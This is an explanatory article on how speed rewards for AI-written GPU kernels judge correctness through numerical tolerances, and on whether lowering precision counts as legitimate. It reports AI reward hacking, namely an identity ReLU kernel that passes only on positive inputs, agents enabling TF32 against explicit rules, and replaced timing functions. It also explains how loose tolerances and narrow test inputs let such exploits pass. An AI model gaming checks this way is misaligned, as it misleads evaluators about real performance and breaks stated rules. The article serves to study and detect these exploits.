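# Numerical tolerance and precision downgrades in rewards for fast code

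## How a speed reward decides that numerical code is correct

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processing unit (GPU). Neural networks consist almost entirely of such operations, so kernel speed largely determines how much a model costs to train and run. AI systems now write kernels, and the people who train and test these systems give faster kernels higher scores. A fast kernel with wrong output is useless, so the score also depends on a correctness check. For numerical code, the check cannot require identical output, so it accepts any output close enough to that of a trusted program, called the reference. Someone has to choose the tolerance, which is how far the output may differ from the reference. A tight tolerance can lead the check to reject good code, while a loose one lets an optimizer gain speed by computing less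 accurately than intended.

Writing fast kernels by hand takes a long time. *KernelFalcon*, a post from the project behind PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, describes hand-tuning as a bottleneck, because teams rarely have time to tune every operation for every array shape, number format and generation of hardware. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of attention, the central operation of the Transformer networks behind today's language models. The first really fast attention kernel, FlashAttention, came five years after the Transformer, and moving it to NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs took two years from their release.

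The work also suits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* post recommends the problem for such training because a machine can time a kernel and compare its output without human help. The lab's benchmark has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole networks. For each task, a model is given a PyTorch reference and must write a faster replacement. The main metric, fast_p, is the share of tasks for which the replacement is correct and more than p times as fast as the reference. In February 2025 the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than a fifth of the tasks. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that by September 2026 GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels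 for 91% of 56 single-operation tasks, and confirms real speedups on 22 of them.

A speed reward grows with measured speedup but counts only if the code passes a correctness check. At the same speed, output that matches the reference to the last bit earns no more than output that barely passes. The optimizer therefore gains nothing from accuracy beyond the threshold, while any speedup that still passes the check increases the reward.

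### Why correct kernels disagree

Requiring identical output doesn't work as a correctness check, because correct programs that add the same numbers in different orders can get different totals. Floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, hold a fixed number of digits, and each addition rounds its result to fit. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with a sum of three numbers. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Neighbouring double-precision numbers around 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so 10²⁰ plus 0.1 rounds back to 10²⁰. The post also takes eight numbers whose true sum is zero and adds them in 10,000 random orders, which gives 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

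GPU kernels add numbers in different orders because they spread a sum over many processor cores. One kernel may have a single core add 100 numbers from left to right, while another splits them into five groups of 20 and then adds the five subtotals. Both methods are correct, but two different kernels for the same operation rarely agree to the last bit. Most kernels do give identical results when rerun on the same input. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and saw no difference. PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2026) states that PyTorch does not guarantee identical bits between releases, or between a GPU and a CPU.

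The size of the disagreement depends heavily on the operation. *MKEvolve* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for writing kernels, lists the largest differences between correct GPU kernels and a version run on an ordinary processor. With standard 32-bit numbers, they range from about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, to about 10⁻³ for a two-dimensional convolution. With a common 16-bit format, the difference for matrix multiplication reaches 0.5. These are absolute differences, and softmax outputs are tiny, so part of the spread reflects the size of the outputs rather than their accuracy. Even so, the gap between two operations in the same format is a factor of 250,000, so a single tolerance is unlikely to suit every operation.

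### Number formats and their speed

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a significand that holds its digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more significand bits give finer precision. The significand of a normal number always begins with a 1, so the formats do not store that bit, and the precision p is one more than the number of stored significand bits. Rounding a number to the nearest representable one causes a relative error of at most u = 2⁻ᵖ, the unit roundoff. The precision and range in the table come from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025), and the layout of the 8-bit formats comes from *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022). *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives the same unit roundoffs as the table for every format except TF32.

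| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Unit roundoff u | Smallest normal value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁶ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2⁻¹²⁶ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2⁻¹⁴ | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 2⁻¹²⁶ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 2⁻⁴ ≈ 0.06 | 2⁻⁶ | 448 |
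| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 2⁻³ ≈ 0.13 | 2⁻¹⁴ | 57,344 |

TF32 is a mode for multiplying FP32 matrices on recent NVIDIA GPUs, in which the hardware reads only the first 10 stored bits of each significand. This gives it FP16's precision and FP32's range. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) mistakenly describes TF32 as having a "19-bit mantissa", presumably because the format has 19 bits in total (10 for the significand, 8 for the exponent and 1 for the sign). PyTorch leaves the mode off by default for matrix multiplication and on for convolutions. A reference that runs a convolution in nominal FP32 may therefore be using TF32 itself, which may partly explain the large convolution figure in *MKEvolve*.

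The coarser formats are faster mainly because of tensor cores, GPU units that multiply small blocks of matrices at once, whereas ordinary cores process one element at a time. A circuit that multiplies two 24-bit significands by the schoolbook method must form 576 one-bit products, compared with 121 for 11-bit significands and 64 for 8-bit ones, so a chip of a given size can fit many more narrow multipliers than wide ones. Tensor cores also round less often. Khattak and Mikaitis explain that full compliance with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, would require substantial rounding logic at every multiply-and-add step. The tensor core of NVIDIA's A100 instead adds eight FP16 products to a running total and rounds once.

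Lowering precision can make code much faster. Zhang and colleagues put TF32 at up to eight times the speed of FP32 on matrix products limited by arithmetic. They also estimated that switching TF32 on in the PyTorch reference, which takes one line of code, would make the reference more than 1.5 times faster on 24% of KernelBench's tasks. *EmuGEMM* (2026) lists a peak rate for 8-bit integers up to 112 times that for double-precision numbers.

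Narrow numbers also save memory traffic, since a BF16 value takes two bytes and an FP32 value takes four. This matters for operations that do little arithmetic and spend their time moving data. A kernel with FP32 inputs must still read them at four bytes each, so the saving applies to the intermediate values it writes to memory and reads back.

A kernel can also lower the accumulation precision, the format in which it keeps a running sum, without changing the precision of its inputs. When PyTorch multiplies BF16 matrices, it normally keeps the running sum in FP32, but by default it lets some GPUs truncate a few intermediate sums to BF16 for speed. A precision downgrade, meaning computation in a coarser format than the task states or implies, is therefore an ordinary engineering choice in many settings, and library authors were making it before AI systems did.

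### The closeness test

Since identical bits are too much to ask, the usual check compares output and reference element by element. It passes the kernel if every element satisfies

|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

Here atol, the absolute tolerance, is a fixed allowance, and rtol, the relative tolerance, adds an allowance proportional to the size of the reference value. According to *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026), most kernel tests apply this check at one fixed shape. Programmers pick the two tolerances by hand, copy them from test to test and seldom revisit them.

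A sample task from Ouyang and colleagues illustrates the arithmetic. It multiplies a matrix of 256 × 131,072 numbers by one of 131,072 × 256, both filled from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Each output is a sum of 131,072 products, and its typical size is the square root of that number, about 362. Suppose the reference value of one element is 361.3, and atol and rtol are both 10⁻², as KernelBench originally set them. The allowance is 0.01 + 0.01 × 361.3 = 3.623, so values from about 357.7 to 364.9 pass. BF16 numbers of this size are 2 apart, so rounding the reference value to BF16 gives 362, an error of 0.7, which passes. Rounding it to the precision of FP16 or TF32 gives 361.25, an error of 0.05, or about a seventieth of the allowance. If both tolerances are 10⁻⁴, the allowance is only 0.036, and both rounded values fail.

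This example rounds only the final value. A real kernel also rounds thousands of intermediate results, and these errors partly cancel and partly build up, so the table of unit roundoffs alone is not enough to predict which kernels a given threshold will reject.

The tolerance is much larger relative to the reference value when that value is near zero. If another element has a reference value of 0.005, rtol contributes almost nothing, but atol alone is twice the value. Under the original thresholds, an output of 0 passes, and so does −0.005, which has the wrong sign. A few such elements among larger ones do little harm, but if all the outputs of a task are this small, the test checks almost nothing, and kernels that skip most of the work can pass.

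### Five random inputs at one shape

No procedure can decide in general whether two programs agree on every input, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, so the check has to use sample inputs. KernelBench runs both programs on five sets of random inputs with fixed array shapes, and the kernel must pass the closeness test on all five.

The choice of five inputs rests on a small experiment with 100 generated kernels. Fifty passed on all five inputs and also on all of 100 inputs. Nineteen returned wrong values on every input in both sets. The rest did not compile, crashed or returned an array of the wrong shape. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others, so the additional inputs caught nothing new. This is decent evidence about the mistakes of early-2025 models, but much weaker evidence about kernels that an optimizer has selected for passing the check, because more inputs drawn the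 same way at the same shape do not test anything that the first five missed.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab deliberately tested kernels at a single shape. It wanted cheap, specialised kernels, and a kernel tuned to one size can run much faster than a general one, so it did not require them to work at other sizes.

The distribution of the inputs is also narrow. The original tasks draw from the standard normal distribution, and task files from 2026 that Zhang and colleagues quote draw uniformly between 0 and 1. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's post on the benchmark's first major revision, announced an optional mix of distributions, including some that are heavy-tailed or strictly positive, but kept the normal distribution as the default. Kernels are therefore rarely tested on large numbers. Even the long sums in the matrix example stay in the low thousands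 at most, far below 65,504, the largest finite value FP16 can represent. A kernel that moved that task from FP32 to FP16 would lose nearly all of its range, and the test would not detect the loss.

### The thresholds in use

At its release, KernelBench set both tolerances to 10⁻², which the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab described as "a generous threshold enabling precision changes and alternative algorithms". This deliberately left enough room for lower precision that, for example, a convolution kernel could convert FP32 inputs to FP16 and convert the result back. All of the benchmark's own reported results are for FP32, according to its README, and support for FP16 and BF16 came later.

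Users soon found the threshold too wide for some tasks. For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI systems, excluded tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, reasoning that floating-point errors would probably dominate there. The Stanford lab responded in version 0.1 by repairing such tasks where it could, so that their outputs would stay in the range the tolerances are meant for. Others changed the threshold instead. *The FM Agent* (October 2025), which describes an AI system tested on KernelBench's hardest level, reported results at 10⁻⁴ rather than 10⁻². The developers said this matched FP16's machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger FP16 number. That gap is actually 2⁻¹⁰, about ten times as large, so their check was much stricter than their explanation suggests.

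By 2026 KernelBench had made the same change. The code that Agarwal and colleagues quote sets both atol and rtol to 10⁻⁴ for FP32 and to 10⁻² for FP16 and BF16.

Zhang and colleagues consider 10⁻⁴ too strict for FP32 and use 10⁻³. They reason that a parallel sum of N numbers has an expected error of about u√N, where u is the unit roundoff. For a million numbers they get 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and they estimate that chains of operations can raise the total to 6 × 10⁻⁴. But they set u to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ (2⁻²³), twice the correct value. With the correct u, the error of a single sum is 6 × 10⁻⁵, which passes at 10⁻⁴, and the estimate for chains falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Their reasoning therefore supports a looser threshold only for long chains of operations.

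PyTorch's developers need a closeness test for their own library, and the *torch.testing* documentation lists its default tolerances. The last column of the table below divides each relative tolerance by the format's unit roundoff to show how many worst-case roundings the tolerance covers.

| Check | Format | atol | rtol | rtol ÷ u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, original | FP32 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | about 168,000 |
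| KernelBench, 2026 | FP32 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | about 1,700 |
| KernelBench, 2026 | FP16 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 20 |
| KernelBench, 2026 | BF16 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 2.6 |
| PyTorch default | FP32 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 22 |
| PyTorch default | FP16 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 2.0 |
| PyTorch default | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 4.1 |

KernelBench's tolerance is loosest, relative to the format's precision, for FP32 tasks, where a downgrade can gain the most speed. Code for an FP32 task can drop to any of three coarser 16- and 19-bit formats, and even the 2026 threshold allows a relative error about 1,700 times FP32's unit roundoff. For BF16, the benchmark's relative tolerance is tighter than PyTorch's, but its absolute tolerance is a thousand times larger.

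PyTorch's default tolerances aren't a natural standard either. The blogger drisspg (2025), who worked out the same ratios for them, looked for a derivation and found nothing better than "vibes". The defaults also flagged 24% of the runs when Shi tested correct kernels from Liger-Kernel, a library for training language models, often because the low-precision reference was less accurate than the kernel. Programmers who meet such false alarms tend to loosen the tolerance. From the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries, Shi estimates that tests were loosened about 2.5 times as often as they were tightened, so KernelBench's change from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ went against the usual trend.

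There are four main views on what such a check should accept. The first is that any kernel within the published tolerance should be rewarded for its speedup. The second is that precision is part of the task, so an FP32 task requires FP32 arithmetic regardless of what the check accepts. The third is that tolerances should be computed from the rounding error a correct kernel could make on the given operation, formats and inputs, rather than picked by hand. The fourth is that no closeness test is enough alone, so it should be combined with proofs or with checks of exact properties, such as softmax outputs summing to one.

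## The view that anything within the stated tolerance is allowed

On this view, a published tolerance sets how much error is acceptable, and an optimizer that uses all of it isn't cheating, just as a machinist isn't cheating by working to a tenth of a millimetre when the drawing allows that much either way. The caller of a kernel sees only its inputs and outputs. The number format used in between is an implementation detail, like the order of the loops, and a competent engineer would also pick the fastest format that is accurate enough. Anyone who needs more accuracy can tighten the tolerance, which takes less effort than reading the code.

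The view also gives the people who train and test models a rule that is easy to apply, because a kernel either passes or fails and nobody has to guess at intentions. Trainers who punished a model for using a tolerance they had published would be treating a bounded approximation like a kernel that skips its work.

The group that built KernelBench is the main proponent of this view. In the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)*, a 2025 post about kernels found by an automated search, the group says that the references are in FP32 and that "given a tolerance threshold (1e-02), using lower precision solutions is valid". The post lists lower precision as one of six kinds of optimization that the search kept finding, along with better memory access and simpler loops. The Decoder's news article *AI-generated CUDA kernels outperform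 PyTorch in several GPU-heavy machine learning benchmarks* likewise counts the switch from FP32 to FP16 among established techniques.

### How the search arrived at an FP16 convolution

The lab's search works in rounds. A language model (OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) reads the ideas tried so far and proposes new ones in plain English. It then writes several versions of the code for each idea, and the next round starts from the fastest correct kernels.

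The post follows one task, a two-dimensional convolution, through this process. A convolution slides small filters over an image and, at each position, adds up the products of filter weights and pixel values. The input is 100 colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, and there are 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels. Each image has three colour channels, so each output is a sum of 3 × 11 × 11 = 363 products. PyTorch took 1.41 milliseconds on an NVIDIA L40S.

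| Round | Main change | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First CUDA version | 7.02 |
| 2 | Convolution rewritten as an FP16 matrix product on tensor cores | 3.46 |
| 4 | Researchers insert a matrix-product kernel from an earlier search | 3.46 |
| 5 | Index calculations stored and reused | 1.91 |
| 6 | More index calculations stored and reused | 1.37 |
| 10 | Stored indices also used for output addresses, avoiding slow divisions | 1.07 |
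| 11 | High/low split removed | 1.21 |
| 12 | Memory loads overlapped with arithmetic | 1.01 |
| 13 | Wider writes to on-chip memory | 0.795 |

Round 2 introduced FP16 and halved the running time. That round also turned the convolution into a matrix product, so we can't attribute the speedup to FP16 alone. The large gains between rounds 4 and 10 came from faster index arithmetic, which has nothing to do with precision.

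Before round 11, the kernel split numbers into a high and a low FP16 part to preserve more digits. The model then proposed dropping the split "if the resulting accuracy is acceptable", which in practice meant within the tolerance. The round-11 kernel was slower than the round-10 one. The final kernel has no split, but rounds 12 and 13 changed other things too, so we can't tell from the times how much speed came from dropping it. The round-10 kernel, which still had the split, already beat PyTorch by about a third.

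Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that the final kernel runs at 179.9% of PyTorch's speed (the two rounded times give 177%). The kernel accepts and returns only FP32 arrays, so a caller would have to read the code to notice that it converts each pixel value and weight to FP16 before multiplying them on tensor cores. It keeps the running sums in FP32.

The post reports no error for this kernel, so these figures are a rough estimate. By default, PyTorch draws the weights of such a convolution uniformly between −1/√363 and 1/√363, or about ±0.052, so their typical size is about 0.03. If the inputs come from the standard normal distribution, a typical product is also about 0.03 and a typical output is 0.03 × √363, or about 0.58. Rounding a number to FP16 changes it by at most 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ of its value and typically by about 2 × 10⁻⁴. Each product contains two rounded numbers, so its relative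 error is about 3 × 10⁻⁴. These errors are positive about as often as negative, so they add up in proportion to √363, as the products do. The typical output error is therefore about 0.58 × 3 × 10⁻⁴, or roughly 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The original KernelBench check allows an error of at least 10⁻², about fifty times the typical error. All 29 million outputs must pass, but the largest error should be only five or six times the typical one, or about 10⁻³, which is a tenth of the allowance. On the tolerance view, the kernel is therefore plainly legitimate. Under the 10⁻⁴ tolerances that KernelBench adopted later, the allowance for a typical output is only 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, so a large share of the outputs would fail against a true FP32 reference. Changing the tolerance can thus make the same code invalid, and holders of this view would regard that as the system working properly.

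### One tolerance permits different precision on different tasks

The argument from the buyer's consent is strongest where someone chose the tolerance with the task in mind. KernelBench applied a tolerance of 10⁻² to all 250 tasks, though what this allows varies greatly from task to task.

PyTorch's documentation page *CUDA semantics* reports a benchmark that multiplies two 10,240 × 10,240 matrices of normally distributed numbers on an A100 and measures the error against a double-precision result. FP32 takes 0.11 seconds and TF32 takes 0.016, about a seventh of the time. The largest error rises from 0.003 to 0.17, but the average size of an output is 81, so most people would consider the TF32 result well within 1%.

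It would still fail the original KernelBench check. A largest error of 0.17 among 105 million outputs implies a typical error of around 0.03. Some outputs are close to zero, where the allowance is barely more than atol (0.01). A rough calculation suggests that about 1% of the outputs would exceed their allowance, and the check rejects a kernel if even one output does. TF32 keeps as many significant digits as FP16, so the check rejects the same precision here that it passes by a wide margin in the FP16 convolution.

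Changing the test data reverses the verdict. If the matrix entries are uniform between 0 and 1, all the products are positive and a typical output is about 2,560. The allowance is then about 26, whereas rounding the inputs to TF32 can shift such a sum by no more than about 5. Nobody's need for accuracy has changed. A defender of the view can correctly answer that the rule is public and treats every optimizer alike. That supports the rule's fairness, but it doesn't show that a buyer considered the error and accepted it.

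### Program search with an error allowance

The idea of giving an optimizer an explicit error budget is older than AI-written kernels. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2014), in *Stochastic optimization of floating-point programs with tunable precision*, treated the optimization of numerical code as a random search over programs, with the required precision as a setting. Compilers usually have to preserve floating-point code as written, because its semantics are complicated and reordering can change the result. An error allowance removes that restriction. In simplified form, the problem is to find the program P that minimises

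running time of P, subject to |P(x) − R(x)| ≤ η for every permitted input x

where R is the original program and η is the error that the user accepts.

The search produced reduced-precision versions of functions from Intel's handwritten numerical library that ran up to six times as fast. It also sped up a direct numerical simulation and a ray tracer by more than 30% end to end. The researchers took the most careful form of the tolerance view, calling the resulting kernels correct because their error stayed within what the application could tolerate.

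Two features of that work are missing from KernelBench. First, the condition covers every permitted input. Schkufza and colleagues could not formally verify most of their optimized programs, so they ran another random search, this time for inputs with the largest error. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of an endless search, but it actively seeks out large errors, which five random draws do not. Second, the researchers had whole applications in which to judge whether a kernel's loss of precision was acceptable. A KernelBench task has no surrounding application, so the tolerance is the only evidence of what a user would accept.

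The requirement to cover every input also means that, in practice, the view allows rounding error but not skipped work. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. If all the test inputs are positive, a kernel that returns its input unchanged has no error, so it passes however tight the tolerance is. Zhang and colleagues caught a model submitting such a kernel. The Stanford team does not defend such kernels. Its version 0.1 post (Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab) lists common reward hacks and explains how to check whether a claimed speedup is plausible. In January 2026 KernelBench also added a program that scans kernel code for suspicious patterns, which *Static Kernel Code Checker* (simonguozirui, 2025) describes as both "strictly prohibited and possible ones".

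### What PyTorch does when the task states FP32

People who hold this view can cite PyTorch as a precedent. From version 1.7 to 1.11, the library used TF32 by default for matrix products and convolutions on GPUs that supported it, even though the arrays were nominally FP32. Its developers relied on the speed gain and on NVIDIA's demonstrations that a range of networks still trained successfully.

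Many users disliked the result, and PyTorch's developers collected their complaints in a forum post. Multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix, which should leave it unchanged, altered its entries. Multiplying the 1 × 1 matrices [1.0] and [1.0001] gave exactly 1, because the TF32 numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart. Some physics models no longer satisfied the conservation laws built into them. NVIDIA turned the mode off in its own PyTorch version of StyleGAN2-ADA, an image generator. Performance analysts at Meta struggled to explain why supposedly FP32 operations ran faster than the hardware's FP32 peak.

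Version 1.12 therefore turned TF32 off for matrix products, mainly so that users would know which arithmetic they were getting. The developers left it on for convolutions, where they had seen hardly any complaints. Linear layers follow the setting for matrix products. Both defaults were still in place in June 2026.

PyTorch still recommends turning the mode on for matrix products in any network that doesn't need full FP32 precision, and says most networks converge the same way with either setting.

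This history supports the claim that lower precision behind an FP32 interface is ordinary engineering. It supports the claim about consent less well, since many people who wrote FP32 turned out to want full FP32 precision. Still, PyTorch's users were complaining about a change that nobody had pointed out to them, whereas a published tolerance at least gives people warning that the arithmetic may be approximate.

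The defaults also affect the Stanford convolution. The L40S supports TF32, so unless the lab changed the setting, PyTorch could use TF32 for its own convolution. The post doesn't include the setting, and PyTorch may choose a full FP32 routine even when TF32 is allowed. But if the reference did use TF32, the AI-written kernel kept as many digits of its inputs as the reference did and gave up only range, so the best-known example of a precision downgrade on KernelBench was hardly a downgrade.

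### What the speedup is measured against

Someone can accept the kernel and still object to its score. A speedup is the reference's time divided by the kernel's time. If the kernel may use FP16 and the reference must use FP32, part of the speedup comes from the difference between the two formats, and anyone could get that part by changing a setting.

The results in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's post fit this objection fairly well:

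| Operation | Stated format | Speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product, 4096 × 4096 | FP32 | 101.3% |
| Convolution | FP32 | 179.9% |
| Convolution, ReLU and max-pooling | FP32 | 290.1% |
| Softmax | FP32 | 111.8% |
| Layer normalization | FP32 | 484.4% |
| Matrix product | FP16 | 52% |
| Attention | FP16 | 9% |

The AI-written kernels were much slower than PyTorch when the task itself was in FP16 and PyTorch could also use the fast hardware. The lab suggests that the FP32 routines were easier to beat because FP32 is less common in current workloads and often less optimized on recent hardware. But precision can't explain all the speedups in the table. Softmax and layer normalization contain no matrix products, so they don't benefit from tensor cores, yet layer normalization has the largest speedup.

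One remedy is to let the reference use lower precision as well. Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and Stanford, did this in July 2026 by timing PyTorch with TF32 switched on. They also made the correctness test stricter by adding hidden inputs. They gave seven models the 250 KernelBench problems, without feedback, and ran the resulting kernels on an H200 GPU. Each model had five attempts per problem, and only its fastest correct kernel counted. The team dropped three problems whose correct output is always zero, then took the geometric mean of each model's speedups on the problems it solved.

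Under the standard protocol, the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. With both changes, its average fell to 0.88, and the other six models averaged between 0.47 and 0.80. No model averaged faster than PyTorch at any of the benchmark's three levels, though GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of individual problems.

The two changes matter in different places. On level 2, which consists of short chains of operations, GPT-5.5 started at 1.67. The TF32 reference alone brought this down to 0.88, and the hidden inputs took off only another 0.03. On the single operations of level 1, the hidden inputs lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the TF32 reference then lowered it to 0.90. The team also counted how many problems each change affected:

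| Problems affected by | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 reference only | 16 | 32 | 5 | 53 |
| Hidden inputs only | 26 | 2 | 1 | 29 |
| Both | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Neither | 58 | 61 | 43 | 162 |

A problem counts as affected by TF32 if at least one of the seven models lost half or more of its speedup. It counts as affected by the hidden inputs if at least one model's kernel passed the standard test and failed the new one. The counts for any single model would be smaller. The low TF32 count on level 3 is consistent with PyTorch's defaults, which already let the reference use TF32 for convolutions. Several of the networks on that level, such as ResNet and DenseNet, spend most of their time on convolutions.

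### Whether the TF32 reference overcorrects

Switching on TF32 makes the reference faster, which lowers every kernel's score by the same factor whether or not the kernel used lower precision. If TF32 makes the reference six times faster, a kernel that works in full FP32 and runs 1.2 times as fast as the FP32 reference drops to a score of 0.2. The fall from 1.43 to 0.88 therefore doesn't measure how much speed models had gained by lowering precision, even after allowing for kernels that failed the stricter test.

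Something like this seems to have happened. The new protocol replaces the reference's time but doesn't switch on TF32 for the generated kernels. Many of these kernels use cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that PyTorch also calls, for their matrix products, and these calls run in FP32 by default. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline penalizes models for delegating work to cuBLAS, and they consider this intentional.

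One of their case studies, a matrix product followed by four fast operations, shows this effect. GPT-5.5 left the matrix product to cuBLAS and merged the other four operations into one kernel, but its code ran at 0.21 times the speed of the TF32 reference. The team says this is because the matrix product takes up most of the running time, so merging the rest saves little. But they estimate that the reference takes 0.8 milliseconds for the matrix product and 0.15 for everything else. A small saving on the 0.15 can't explain why the code takes nearly five times as long as the reference, but leaving the matrix product in FP32 could.

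The BF16 comparison supports the same conclusion. The team converted the references and inputs to BF16, which PyTorch and cuBLAS both run on tensor cores by default, and told the models to optimize for it. GPT-5.5's average on level 2 rose from 0.85 to 1.63, and five of the seven models averaged above 1 there. In the case study, the speedup rose from 0.21 to 1.70 with the same strategy of merging operations.

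Zhang and colleagues seem right to conclude that the poor FP32 scores come from the baseline and not from a basic lack of ability in the models. Their explanation of why scores rise in BF16 is weaker. They argue that tensor cores process BF16 twice as fast as TF32 while memory speed stays the same, so memory traffic takes up a larger share of the time and merging operations saves more. But a BF16 number also has half as many bytes as an FP32 one, so the time for memory traffic should halve too, leaving the shares about the same. A simpler explanation is that both sides of the ratio use the same arithmetic in BF16. Some of the rise may also reflect a change in which problems count, because GPT-5.5 solved 99% of level 2 in FP32 and only 84.5% in BF16.

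If the published error is acceptable in the submitted code, it is also acceptable in the baseline. Applied consistently, the tolerance view would therefore replace both baselines now in use with the fastest library routine that passes the same check. On some tasks that would be TF32, and on others FP16 or BF16, which run about twice as fast as TF32 on tensor cores. Lower precision would still be allowed, but switching formats would earn no reward by itself, because the baseline would already use the lower precision. The Stanford convolution would be compared with PyTorch's FP16 version, a comparison that the post doesn't report. The lab's FP16 matrix product ran at about half the speed of PyTorch's, so the convolution might not have been faster in that comparison.

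## The view that precision is part of the task

On this view, a kernel that converts the inputs of an FP32 task to FP16, computes in FP16 and converts the result back has done an easier task, even if every output passes the check.

The main argument is that a number format gives a guarantee for every input, while a closeness test checks only a few. FP32 limits the relative error of every product within its normal range. If a kernel first converts its inputs to FP16, an input of 70,000 becomes infinity, and a test on KernelBench's small random inputs would miss this at any tolerance.

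On this view, a kernel's users should also be the ones to choose its precision, because they know what they will do with its output and the optimizer usually doesn't. They can change the types in the task if FP16 is good enough for them. If the optimizer makes the choice silently, they may find out only when something breaks, as PyTorch's users did when the library adopted TF32. A benchmark has a further reason to forbid the switch, because it is supposed to measure skill at speeding up a given computation, and moving to lower-precision arithmetic takes little skill.

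The view that precision is part of the task is more convincing when the task states the precision rule explicitly, but most tasks state only the types of the arrays. PyTorch by default allows TF32 in convolutions on FP32 arrays, so a model that has learned from PyTorch code could reasonably conclude that "FP32" describes only how a kernel stores its inputs and outputs.

### A benchmark that forbids lower precision

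Turing's *Introducing KernelQuest* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks, 72 in FP32 and 28 in FP16, that ask for kernels in Triton, a GPU programming language. On the FP32 tasks, the rules forbid both TF32 and conversions to lower precision. For each task, a human engineer has already written a kernel that reaches the speed target under the same rules. The median target for single operations is 4.14 times the speed of PyTorch, so large speedups are possible under a strict precision rule.

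One task is an attention operation followed by three that take less compute. Eleven of twelve runs by AI agents produced a kernel that Turing could time, and all eleven beat the target of 1.63 times PyTorch's speed. Only the slowest passed. It ran at 1.70 times PyTorch's speed and computed attention in full FP32. Of the ten that failed, seven ran their dot products on tensor cores, and an eighth emulated FP32 on half-precision hardware, which is the hardest case for this view.

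Turing tells the agents the rules in advance, but GPT-5.6 Sol still lowered the precision of FP32 arithmetic in 45 of its 300 runs, each time by switching on TF32. Claude Opus 5 lowered it in 18 of its 300. These downgrades therefore weren't misunderstandings about what FP32 means.

### NVIDIA's compromise

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark NVIDIA released in March 2026, has a more lenient rule. It contains 235 problems for the B200 GPU, drawn from 124 AI models. Each problem comes with a PyTorch reference and lists the shape and number format of every input and output. The main arrays are in BF16 for 107 problems, FP32 for 79, and 8-bit or 4-bit formats for most of the rest. These lists don't cover intermediate results, so they aren't full precision plans.

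The tolerances are set more carefully than KernelBench's. A problem typically has about 16 workloads, which are versions of the task with different array shapes. Each workload has its own atol and rtol, along with a "matched ratio", presumably the share of elements that must fall within them. For the BF16 and FP32 problems, the team ran the reference repeatedly on random inputs, measured the absolute tolerance the runs required, and set the threshold at 1.25 times that value.

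Lin and colleagues don't explain what they compared the reference runs with. Comparing the reference with itself on the same input would usually give a tolerance of zero. The comparison matters because a margin of 25% is small enough that a correct kernel that adds in a different order could exceed it.

To catch cheating, a language model reads each submission's source code for suspicious patterns before it runs. While the submission runs, the test program counts threads, confirms that nobody has replaced the timing functions, gives the kernel fresh copies of its inputs and repeats the correctness test on new random data. These run-time checks mostly target kernels that keep work out of the measured time or reuse old results. The only defence the paper lists against precision downgrades is tighter tolerances.

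The benchmark also estimates the shortest time the GPU could take on each task, based on the amount of arithmetic and memory traffic. A kernel that beats this limit gets a closer inspection. If the estimate assumes FP32 speeds, this could expose an FP16 kernel on an arithmetic-heavy FP32 task, but only if the kernel beats the limit.

Lin and colleagues report these counts:

| Exploit | Kernels | Share of submissions |
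|---|---|---|
| Precision downgrade | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
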